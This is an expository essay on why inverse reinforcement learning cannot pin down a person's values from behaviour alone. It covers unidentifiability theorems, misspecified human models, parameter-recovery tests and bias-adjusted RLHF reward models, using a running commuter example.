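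Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), call this kind of ambiguity "representational" and regard it as superficial, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. That is fair for an assistant with one user. But if two commuters want the last hire bicycle, an assistant meant to give it to whoever cares more would have to compare their reward scales, which it can't do from their choices.

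### One environment fits many reward functions

Suppose the observer knows β and knows that the commuter has no habits, biases or social pressures. The reward function is still not settled, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Write V(s) for the value of being in state *s* under the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

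The softmax probability of an action is then exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms, and replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γV(s′), gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

The observer can measure π(a | s) but not V. Suppose they choose any number *v(s)* for each state and use these numbers in place of V to calculate a reward. With this reward, Q(s, a) equals (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s). Because the probabilities add up to 1, the sum of exp(βQ) over the actions is exp(βv(s)), so the value of the state is v(s). The chosen numbers thus satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and the resulting policy is the observed one. Every choice of *v* therefore gives a reward function that fits the observed policy perfectly.

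Counting also shows that the policy leaves one number in the reward function undetermined for each state. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function has *nk* numbers, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002, and stresses that richer data of the same kind do not help.

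In practice, the observer can't tell how much the commuter enjoys the ride and how much they want its later benefits. The original commuter gets 0.35 from the ride itself and 0.45 from later benefits such as better health. Another might get the full 0.8 from the ride and nothing from later benefits, yet cycle just as often. If a gym opened on the ground floor of the office, the first might start driving and exercise there, while the second would keep cycling.

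*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. An AI system using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It could then offer her vaccinations against diseases she has no chance of catching.

An analyst can single out one reward function by adding a condition, which economists call a normalisation. A common one fixes the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the approach to other conditions and shows how to recover the reward that satisfies them from an estimate of the policy. But the analyst has to assume the condition, and the result may be wrong if the assumption is. For example, setting the reward for driving to zero in every state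 gives the right result only if driving is equally rewarding whatever the weather, traffic or destination.

### When a bias passes for a reward

On an ordinary morning, a bias of 2.3 towards driving produces the same behaviour as valuing driving at 0.86 instead of 0.4. An observer can distinguish the two using earlier choices that affect whether the car is available.

Suppose the car is at a repair shop, and on Sunday evening a commuter with no habits decides whether to collect it. Without the car, they will cycle or take the bus on Monday, which is worth 0.75 on average. If they really value driving at 0.86, having the car raises the average to 0.80. If they only have the bias, and know it, having the car lowers the average to 0.57, because they will often drive when cycling would have been better. With β = 5, they collect the car 57% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second.

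This test works only if the commuter foresees the bias. Someone who expected to choose perfectly on Monday would be indifferent about the car and collect it half the time. The observer must also assume that collecting the car has no appeal or drawback of its own. An unrestricted reward function could include a dislike of repair shops, which would explain the 30% equally well.

The same test applies to a habit in the product form, which acts as a bias term.

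### When shared circumstances pass for conformity

People in the same office may all drive to work because they copy one another or because they share a free car park. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski named the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, comparing it to the difficulty of telling whether a person's mirror image causes their movements or reflects them.

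A simple version uses a straight-line model. Let *y* be a person's inclination to drive, *x* their distance from work, x̄ the average distance in their office and *m* the average inclination to drive there:

y = cx + kx̄ + Jm

The coefficient *J* measures conformity. The coefficient *k* measures the effect of circumstances that come with having colleagues who live far away, such as a bigger car park. Averaging over everyone in the office gives m = (c + k)x̄ / (1 − J), so *m* is always the same multiple of x̄. Substituting this back leaves

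y = cx + [(k + Jc) / (1 − J)] · x̄

The observer can estimate *c* and the number in square brackets, but not *J* and *k* separately. For example, if *c* is 0.4, the bracketed number is 0.4 both when conformity is strong and the car park has no effect (J = 0.5, k = 0) and when there is no conformity and the car park has a large effect (J = 0, k = 0.4).

Softmax choice partly solves this problem because it makes the relationship between *m* and x̄ curved. Brock and Durlauf showed that this can make conformity identifiable in principle. But the estimate depends on assuming the right form of noise, and it still fails if the offices share circumstances that the observer hasn't measured. It would be safer to change only what some colleagues do. For example, a researcher could give free bus passes to a few people in randomly chosen offices and see whether those without passes start taking the bus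 too. This assumes that the passes affect the others only through their colleagues' behaviour.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

So far the observer has known the form of the human policy but not all of its parameters. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the observer can infer if the form is also unknown. They define a planner *p* as a rule that turns a reward function *R* into a policy, p(R). The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and wants to split it into a planner and a reward function.

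For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with p(R) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an AI system does when it has only behaviour to learn from, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

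Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

- The person has no preferences and simply follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always maximises the immediate reward.
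- The person gets a reward of −1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else, and always minimises the immediate reward.

A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these absurd explanations. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

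A fourth construction starts from the true explanation and reverses both parts. The commuter most wants to drive and least wants to cycle, but uses a planner that tends to pick whatever they want least. The behaviour is the same, and the program needs only two extra minus signs. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People in different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. This argument is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest of the paper. A reasonable explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy,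 since human behaviour is complex too. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include the reasonable one to produce the policy.

The argument may also prove too much. A single law that lists everything that happens would "explain" the history of the universe, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists find better laws. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the paper shows that simplicity is useless, but it doesn't address the reversed explanation, because a program that searches for the worst option is just as short as one that searches for the best.

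An observer therefore needs some assumption about how people pursue their goals that doesn't come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The very weak assumption that people's deliberate choices tend to favour what they want is enough to reject the reversed commuter. It isn't enough to tell whether the commuter has a driving habit or a cycling habit, because the deliberate choices are sensible in both cases.

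In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples for which the reward function is already known, so nobody has to write down a planner. They prove that, with enough examples and under standard assumptions, the method does as well as any method could on average. It scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations.

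The theorem still holds, because the known rewards serve as the missing assumption. The new behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the examples. Researchers can meet both conditions for a robot arm by assigning the goals themselves, but they can't for commuters. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration of β has the same limitation.

### Watching people in different environments

If the planner is known, observing behaviour in a second environment can resolve most of the ambiguity about the reward function that remains after the first. Cao and colleagues consider two people with the same reward function who differ in their discount factors or in where their actions lead. The formula for *r* must give the same reward for both people in every state and for every action, which produces *nk* equations for the 2*n* unknown state values. If the environments differ enough, these equations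 determine the reward function up to a constant.

An example with two discount factors shows how this works. Suppose cycling brings a benefit *h* the next day, and let *d* be the difference in immediate reward between cycling and driving. One commuter has γ = 0.9 and values cycling at 0.40 more than driving. Another has γ = 0.5 and values it at 0.20 more. Then

d + 0.9h = 0.40
d + 0.5h = 0.20

so h = 0.5 and d = −0.05. The observer now knows that both commuters find driving slightly more pleasant and cycle for the later benefit.

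The answer is sensitive to the assumed discount factors. If the observer believed that the second commuter's discount factor was 0.7, they would get *h* = 1 and *d* = −0.5, which doubles the estimated later benefit and makes the ride itself seem unpleasant. Commuters with similar discount factors are also less informative. With factors of 0.90 and 0.85, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured differences would change *h* by 0.2.

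*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in simulations. In a toy environment with only two demonstrators, some reward function fitted their behaviour perfectly for every combination of assumed discount factors, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. Across the paper's full set of test environments, only the true discount factors allowed a fit.

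Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test whether two environments differ enough by writing the equations as a matrix and computing its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The rank must be 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of states. The 1 is subtracted because no choice can reveal the constant. The requirement is easier to meet when there are fewer unknowns, for example when the reward is a weighted sum of travel time, cost and exercise.

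They also prove that some preferences stay hidden however many people one observes. The weather doesn't depend on how anyone travels to work, so if the commuter gets an extra reward on every sunny day, all their options improve equally and their choices stay the same. An observer who only watches them commute can never learn that they love sunshine. This is harmless for an assistant that plans journeys, but it matters if the commuter asks for help choosing a city to live in.

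Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so researchers have recently studied which environments to observe. Amin and Singh prove that if an observer could choose any environment, the number of environments needed would grow only logarithmically with the number of states. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed list of environments. Its method first goes through the whole list, then repeatedly chooses the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. It learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The method requires a known level of noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If the assumed noise is wrong, the guarantee includes an extra error that grows with how far the demonstrator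 falls short of the assumed model.

Inferring one person's rewards from long-term observation is also difficult because their tastes may change. A reward function that can change every day will fit almost any behaviour, so Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward function that changes as few times as possible, or one built from as few features as possible. Both conditions are reasonable for someone who makes softmax choices. But if the commuter's driving habit faded over a winter, a method that doesn't model habits would have to explain the change by assuming that they gradually stopped liking cars.

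All these results rely on a known planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the ambiguity caused by unknown irrationality may remain however many tasks one observes. Observing behaviour in different environments can separate habits and pressures from values only if the observer knows which components the difference affects.

### Changing one component at a time

The most direct approach is to change the outcomes and observe behaviour before habits adjust, as the devaluation test does. Suppose the commuter learns that driving would be disastrous tomorrow. Under the mixture, deliberate choice avoids the car, but the commuter still drives 36% of the time out of habit. Making cycling or the bus disastrous instead would leave each at 2%. These three figures add up to ν = 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the habit policy. Subtracting them from the original frequencies and dividing the results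 by the remaining 0.60 gives the softmax probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

This works only if the mixture is the right model and ν stays the same when the stakes are high, which is hard to believe of a real disaster. Smaller changes are more realistic but harder to interpret. Each change also has only one first morning, so a single commuter provides only one choice per change. To estimate a frequency, researchers would need many similar commuters or many unrelated changes.

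The observer can also measure how much a known charge, such as £5 for parking, reduces the odds that a commuter deliberately chooses to drive, and use this to express the commuter's values and noise in pounds. This sets the scale for one person, assuming they care about money to the same degree throughout. The observer still cannot tell whether £5 matters equally to two people.

Time pressure could separate habit from noise. Hurrying might make the commuter rely more on habit, or it might make their deliberate choices worse. The table shows what would happen if time pressure raised ν to 0.8 or lowered β to 1.

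| | Cycle | Bus | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| More habit (ν = 0.8) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| More noise (β = 1) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

A hurried commuter drives more often whether they fall back on habit or choose more randomly, but the change in bus use distinguishes the two. They take the bus less often if they fall back on habit and more often if they choose more randomly. This comparison assumes that hurrying doesn't change how much the commuter values each option. Outside the laboratory it often does, since someone who is late has a good reason to avoid a slow bus. Experimenters avoid this problem by limiting the time to decide without changing the consequences of each choice.

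To estimate social pressure, an observer can compare choices that colleagues see with choices they don't. With a pressure of 1 towards driving, the mixture gives frequencies of 0.37, 0.15 and 0.49, which return to 0.42, 0.17 and 0.41 when nobody is watching. An observer who ignored the habit and estimated the pressure from the change in the log odds of driving against the bus would get 0.29 instead of 1, because pressure has no effect on mornings when the person acts from habit. The components therefore have to be estimated together.

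The comparison also assumes that people believe they are unobserved and that being watched changes nothing else. It measures only the part of a norm that depends on an audience, and most of the rule-following in Gächter and colleagues' experiments did not depend on one. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* models people choosing between gambles while observed, and attributes the effect of observation to a shift in how people choose, based on what they have learned about the observers' preferences. An observed choice can therefore depend on who is watching as well as on whether anyone is watching.

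Finally, an observer can ask people about their preferences and reasons. A commuter who says "I'd rather cycle, but I never think of it in time" provides information that years of travel records could not. People can also say that they love sunshine, or whether they cycle for the exercise or the ride. These reports are reliable only if people know their reasons and state them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people often overlook their own biases. Speaking is also a kind of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and an observer needs an assumption about when to believe what people say. Still, it seems safer to assume that people usually mean what they say in private than to assume that nobody has habits.

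### Acting when several explanations remain

Some ambiguity will usually remain. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that fits the data, called the feasible set, and choose the action whose worst result across that set is least bad. They call the size of this worst result the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task.

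How much behaviour reveals depends on what the assistant has to do. All five accounts of the commuter predict tomorrow's journey equally well, so the data are fully informative for that task. But the accounts disagree about how much better cycling is than driving. Leaving out the account based on habit alone, they give values of 0.4, about 0, 0.4 and −0.4. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which could be off by as much as 0.4. If other evidence rules out a cycling habit, the best estimate becomes 0.2 and the possible error falls to 0.2, although none of the remaining accounts gives a value of 0.2. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that the safest reward function need not be one that fits the data.

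The worst-case approach is cautious, but one far-fetched candidate reward function can determine the result. Without any assumption about the planner, the feasible set contains every reward function, so the worst case gives no guidance.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes less than a full model of choice. It requires only a declared limit, for each person, on how far their behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions consistent with every declared limit, so adding people can only shrink the set. The paper proves that the method can sometimes recover the right set even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, provided the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough.

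For the commuter, the best option is worth 0.8 and their actual choices are worth 0.6 on average, a shortfall of 0.2. A declared limit of 0.1 on the shortfall would wrongly exclude their true values. A limit slightly above 0.2 would include them, but also the reversed values of the cycling-habit account, which give about the same shortfall. Observing more people would help only if they shared the commuter's values and made different kinds of errors.

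### Parameter-recovery tests

A parameter that unlimited data would settle may still be impossible to estimate from a few hundred choices. Psychologists check this with parameter recovery, one of the standard tools of computational modelling, a field for which Wilson and Collins (2019) wrote a practical guide, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes four steps:

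1. Fit the model to real people's responses.
2. Use the fitted parameters to simulate new responses.
3. Fit the model again, this time to the simulated responses.
4. Compare the new parameters with the ones that produced the simulation.

A parameter recovery test simulates behaviour using a model's estimated parameters, then fits the model to the simulated behaviour to see whether it produces the same estimates. If it doesn't, the original estimates mean little. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* fitted a model in which evidence builds up until the person responds, and the model reproduced the behaviour well in every condition. But the recovery test showed that several combinations of parameters fitted equally well, so we can't tell from the individual values which part of the decision a habit had changed.

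Parameters can also trade off against each other. In a two-option task, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* found a correlation of −0.79 between the recovered strengths of random and value-guided exploration. When the fit overestimated one, it tended to underestimate the other. This is a practical version of the ambiguity between β and the values.

More data do not always help recover a model's parameters. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* reports poor recovery of a scaling parameter in a task with two options, which it attributes to choices depending only on differences in value. Even with all noise removed, recovery of the variation in value between items was only modest, which suggests that the model had too many parameters. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* reports that models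 giving different weights to good and bad outcomes were essentially unidentifiable, even without noise. The fitting procedure consistently selected the simpler model, even for data generated by the more complex one.

A complicated model's parameters can be recovered from behaviour if the task suits the model. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* simulated 200 people, each with seven parameters and making 200 choices, and recovered every parameter well. The chances of reward drifted throughout the task, so the options kept changing in value. The choices of a commuter who has the same three options every morning provide far less varied data.

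In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) note that many studies have found that people learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes. They show that a tendency to repeat choices can produce the same pattern if the model leaves that tendency out.

Suppose someone values two options at 0.5 each, learns from good and bad outcomes at the same rate of 0.3, and has a habit that adds 0.75 to the log odds of repeating the last choice. After a good outcome, worth 1, the value of the chosen option rises to 0.65. With β = 5, the log odds of choosing it again are 5 × 0.15 + 0.75 = 1.5. After a bad outcome, worth 0, the value falls to 0.35 and the log odds are −0.75 + 0.75 = 0. With the same β, a model without repetition can match both figures only if the learning rate is 0.6 for good outcomes and 0 for bad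 ones. An observer using that model would wrongly conclude that this person ignores bad outcomes, because it mistakes their tendency to repeat choices for a difference in learning.

Sugawara and Katahira use a hybrid model that includes both repetition and separate learning rates. In simulations, it identified the true process. Longer records make this possible, because a learned value remains after the person switches to something else, while a bias towards the last choice shifts to the new option. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* applied the hybrid model to people who kept approaching an avatar that often reacted badly to them. It attributed their persistence to a tendency to repeat choices, though an observer might have attributed it to unusual optimism or strong attraction.

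A model can pass a recovery test and still be wrong, because the simulated choices come from the model itself. If the observer from the beginning of this section simulated a commuter who valued driving at 0.18 more than the bus, the softmax model would recover 0.18 almost exactly. A related test, model recovery, simulates choices from several rival models and checks whether the fitting procedure can identify which one produced them. If the procedure had only the frequencies of the three modes of travel, it could not distinguish any of the five accounts of the commuter from the others, and the observer would at least know that they needed a different kind of evidence.

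## What a wrong human model does to the inferred values

If the commuter has no driving habit and makes softmax choices at β = 5, as the observer assumes, then after 100 mornings the observer's estimate of the gap in value between cycling and driving will typically be within about 0.07 of the true figure, 0.4. After 10,000 mornings it will typically be within about 0.007, because the commuter's errors are random and average out.

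If the commuter has the driving habit from the earlier sections, with ν = 0.4, and the observer's model stays the same, the estimated gap settles at about 0, as in the previous section, and its margin of error shrinks just as quickly. More data only makes the observer more certain that the commuter likes driving as much as cycling.

With enough data, maximum likelihood picks the reward function *R* that maximises

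Σ π*(a) · log π̃(a | R)

where π* is the person's real behaviour and π̃ is the policy the observer assumes. This is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the two. The best-fitting *R* is sure to be close to the true one only if π̃ is close enough to the truth. Bayesian inference has the same problem. A typical morning of the habitual commuter's record multiplies the odds in favour of equal values for cycling and driving, against the true values, by 1.45. After 20 mornings the odds are about 1,800 to 1.

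### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that one planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, produces the person's behaviour, and that the observer infers the reward function by inverting a different planner. They ask when the inferred reward function is guaranteed to be good enough, by two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best option is unavailable. If the bicycle has a puncture, for example, an assistant needs to know whether the commuter prefers the bus or the car.

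| Model the observer assumes | Real behaviour for which it finds the best policies | Real behaviour for which it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Only perfect rationality | None |
| Softmax choice with ordinary Q values | Any in which the best action is always the most common | Softmax choice with any β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Maximum entropy with any weight on randomness |

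Softmax choice is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect rationality. If people really follow the power rule, an observer who assumes softmax will still identify their best option, because the power rule also makes better actions more likely. But the observer may misjudge how much better one option is than another, and so rank some policies wrongly.

Even a slight habit fails the weaker standard, because the guarantee has to hold for every reward function. Someone who is almost indifferent between cycling and driving will drive more often than they cycle if they have any driving habit. The commuter prefers cycling strongly enough that, at a habit weight of 0.40, they still cycle on 42% of mornings and drive on 41%. At 0.41 the two figures swap, and the observer concludes that driving is best.

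None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish the commuter's reward function from one that adds 0.9 for driving today and subtracts 1 tomorrow, because the discounted changes cancel out. If the commuter's discount factor is really 0.5 and the assistant later plans with that figure and the altered reward function, driving gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This is twice cycling's lead at that discount factor, so the assistant recommends driving. The models are just as sensitive to wrong assumptions about where actions lead.

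These results are strict, since they require the inferred reward function to be exactly right by one standard or the other. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount factor to do only slight damage, but did not analyse that case. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions. Ordinary distance would be misleading, because multiplying a reward function by 100 moves it far away without changing the behaviour it leads to, and a tiny reward function is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour. The new distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Very mild misspecification can still lead to very large errors by this measure.

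### How quickly the error grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a worst case. They prove that when actions are continuous, a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if an unknown parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The observer assumes softmax choice, which is correct except that when θ is near 0, the person is far more drawn to a tiny interval around one particular high number than softmax predicts. If the observer sees only that number chosen, they will infer that θ is near 1. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so this mistake can happen even when the real and assumed policies are arbitrarily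 close.

This requires a quirk at exactly the recorded actions, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The commuter has only three options, so their policy has no room for such an interval. But a small error in the model can matter if an action is rare. Suppose driving would be a disaster, with a value of −1. A softmax commuter would drive on about one morning in 11,000. If they also choose at random on 3% of mornings, they will drive on about 1% of all mornings, and an observer who ignores these lapses will infer that driving is worth −0.05. The KL divergence between the real and assumed policies is 0.04, a tenth of what it was for the driving habit, yet the error in the value of driving is more than twice as large.

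Hong and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · KL(π* ‖ π̃)

so improving the human model steadily lowers the limit on the error in the reward. The KL divergence here is an average over the situations the person actually encounters. The main condition is strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount *c*.

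For softmax choice with the value of driving as the only unknown, the curve bends by β²p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of driving. This is close to zero when driving is very rare or almost certain, so the bound becomes very loose. The product form bends in the same way, because its habit acts as a bias term. The mixture breaks the condition because the commuter still drives on 36% of mornings however bad driving becomes. The curve therefore flattens out at the bottom, and a rising curve that starts flat has to bend upwards. As a result, the theorem does not cover lapses or a person who acts from habit with a fixed probability.

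Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail, as on a small grid where moving up is best when the reward parameter is low or high but not when it is in between. They also derive bounds for particular biases, including a wrong discount factor. With three actions, rewards of at most 0.4, β = 1, an assumed γ of 0.9 and a true γ of 0.8, the bound on the KL divergence is 12. The driving habit produced a divergence of only 0.37, which was enough to hide the commuter's whole preference for cycling. The bound shows that the error shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it is too loose to establish how close the two need to be.

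Their experiments are more informative. On three small grids, simulated people tried to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava, and could settle for a smaller reward on the way. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the goal's inferred value grew gradually as the real policy diverged from the assumed one. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, where the unknown was the landing pad's position.

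In one experiment with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model of the players towards the imitation network.

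This is encouraging, but the inference had to find only one number in each experiment, and the imitation network stood in for the real people. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and measures errors by ordinary distance. The two pairs of results are compatible, since a slightly wrong model can do great damage but usually did not in the few tasks tried so far. Nobody has shown which outcome to expect for a person with strong habits and many unknown preferences.

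### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A noisily rational person's choices can reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational person's. A perfectly rational commuter cycles every day, which shows only that cycling is their best option. A softmax commuter sometimes takes the bus and occasionally drives, and the frequencies show how much better each option is than the next.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this holds for many other kinds of error. They simulated people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, shrinking the discount factor made the simulated people short-sighted, and distorting the probabilities of what happens next made them optimistic or gave them an illusion of control. They used simulations because nobody knows real people's reward functions well enough to check the inferred rewards.

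In 20 small random environments, an observer who knew exactly how a person erred tried to identify the person's reward function from 64 candidates. With 30 recorded actions, every kind of error except loss aversion led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality did.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. Far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their reward function. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while other short-sighted drivers merged. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than guessing, when drivers had the longest planning horizon, and 50% when they had the shortest.

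The benefit depends on the errors varying with what the person wants. A habit built by repetition doesn't, so the habitual mornings only lower the share of the record that gives evidence of the person's preferences.

The benefit also disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues modelled people with other biases as making softmax choices, the inferences were often worse than the prior beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The softmax observer infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

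The observer did not always need an exact model. Assuming the right kind of error with the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming softmax. So did confusing a low discount factor with a fixed planning horizon, which are both forms of short-sightedness. But an approximate model isn't always enough. In Peysakhovich's experiment with donuts and kale, a two-system model failed on people who differed from it only in what system 1 expected.

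### Language models trained on human comparisons

Companies that build language models face the same problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* that explains their choices. The usual assumption is softmax choice between two options:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

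Developers usually give every comparison the same β, which treats all disagreement with the true scores as random error of the same size. If three in four people prefer a response that contains a fallacy, the reward model will score that response higher by log(3)/β. Changing β alters the size of this gap but can't reverse it.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

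β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is now a threshold and *k* sets how sharply β falls around it. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with *D* = 0.8 gets 0.05. The judge assesses the chosen response as well as the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps a high β.

This can overturn a majority. Let *d* be the score of the sound response minus that of the fallacious one, and suppose three biased choices favour the fallacious response while one unbiased choice favours the sound one. The log-likelihood has a single peak, and its slope at *d* = 0 is (β_unbiased − 3β_biased)/2, so the sound response gets the higher score only if β_unbiased is more than three times β_biased.

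Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They simulated people who chose the biased answer a fixed share of the time, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train the language model Mistral 7B. Before this training, Mistral gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

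| Biased choices per unbiased choice | β = 1 throughout | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Neither lower fixed values of β nor random ones did better than β = 1. The method also improved a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthful answers, barely changed. On a smaller set of 205 questions, the adjusted method reached 49.2%, against about 10% for a fixed β. With only 21 test questions, however, its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

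The results depend heavily on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted method beat the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the cases where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. They chose *k* and θ using questions with known answers.

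The method is promising for questions that have a correct answer but harder to justify for preferences. A judge might decide that the commuter's stated preference for driving is status quo bias and give it almost no weight, when the commuter simply likes driving. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone can't show which is right, so the judge has to assume an answer. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism and argue that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. They also simulated the biased choices, so the experiment does not show how well the judge would spot the mixture of bias, fatigue and honest disagreement in real comparisons.

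Lowering β is also the wrong remedy when people answer a different question from the one the developer has in mind. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider someone comparing two routes for a self-driving car: a short one along a cliff edge and a long one inland. The cliff route is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it doesn't. A person who overestimates the car will recommend the cliff route, and may do so every time. Treating such consistent answers as noisy would discard useful information. In their human study, changing what people believed about an AI agent's abilities changed their preferences. The developer would do better to tell people what the system can do, or to include their beliefs in the model.

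### Learning the human model from data

Researchers have also tried to learn the human model instead of writing it down. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) was an early attempt. One of its methods required policies paired with known reward functions. It used these pairs to train a neural network, built to imitate repeated Bellman updates, to predict how people with a given reward function behave. To infer a new person's reward, the method kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one. Another version tried to learn the human model and the reward together.

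The first method can separate values from biases only because someone supplies the known rewards, and it assumes that new people err in the same way as those in the training set. It worked only on small grids. It improved very little on assuming softmax, which the researchers attributed to the network planning less reliably than exact calculation. They concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

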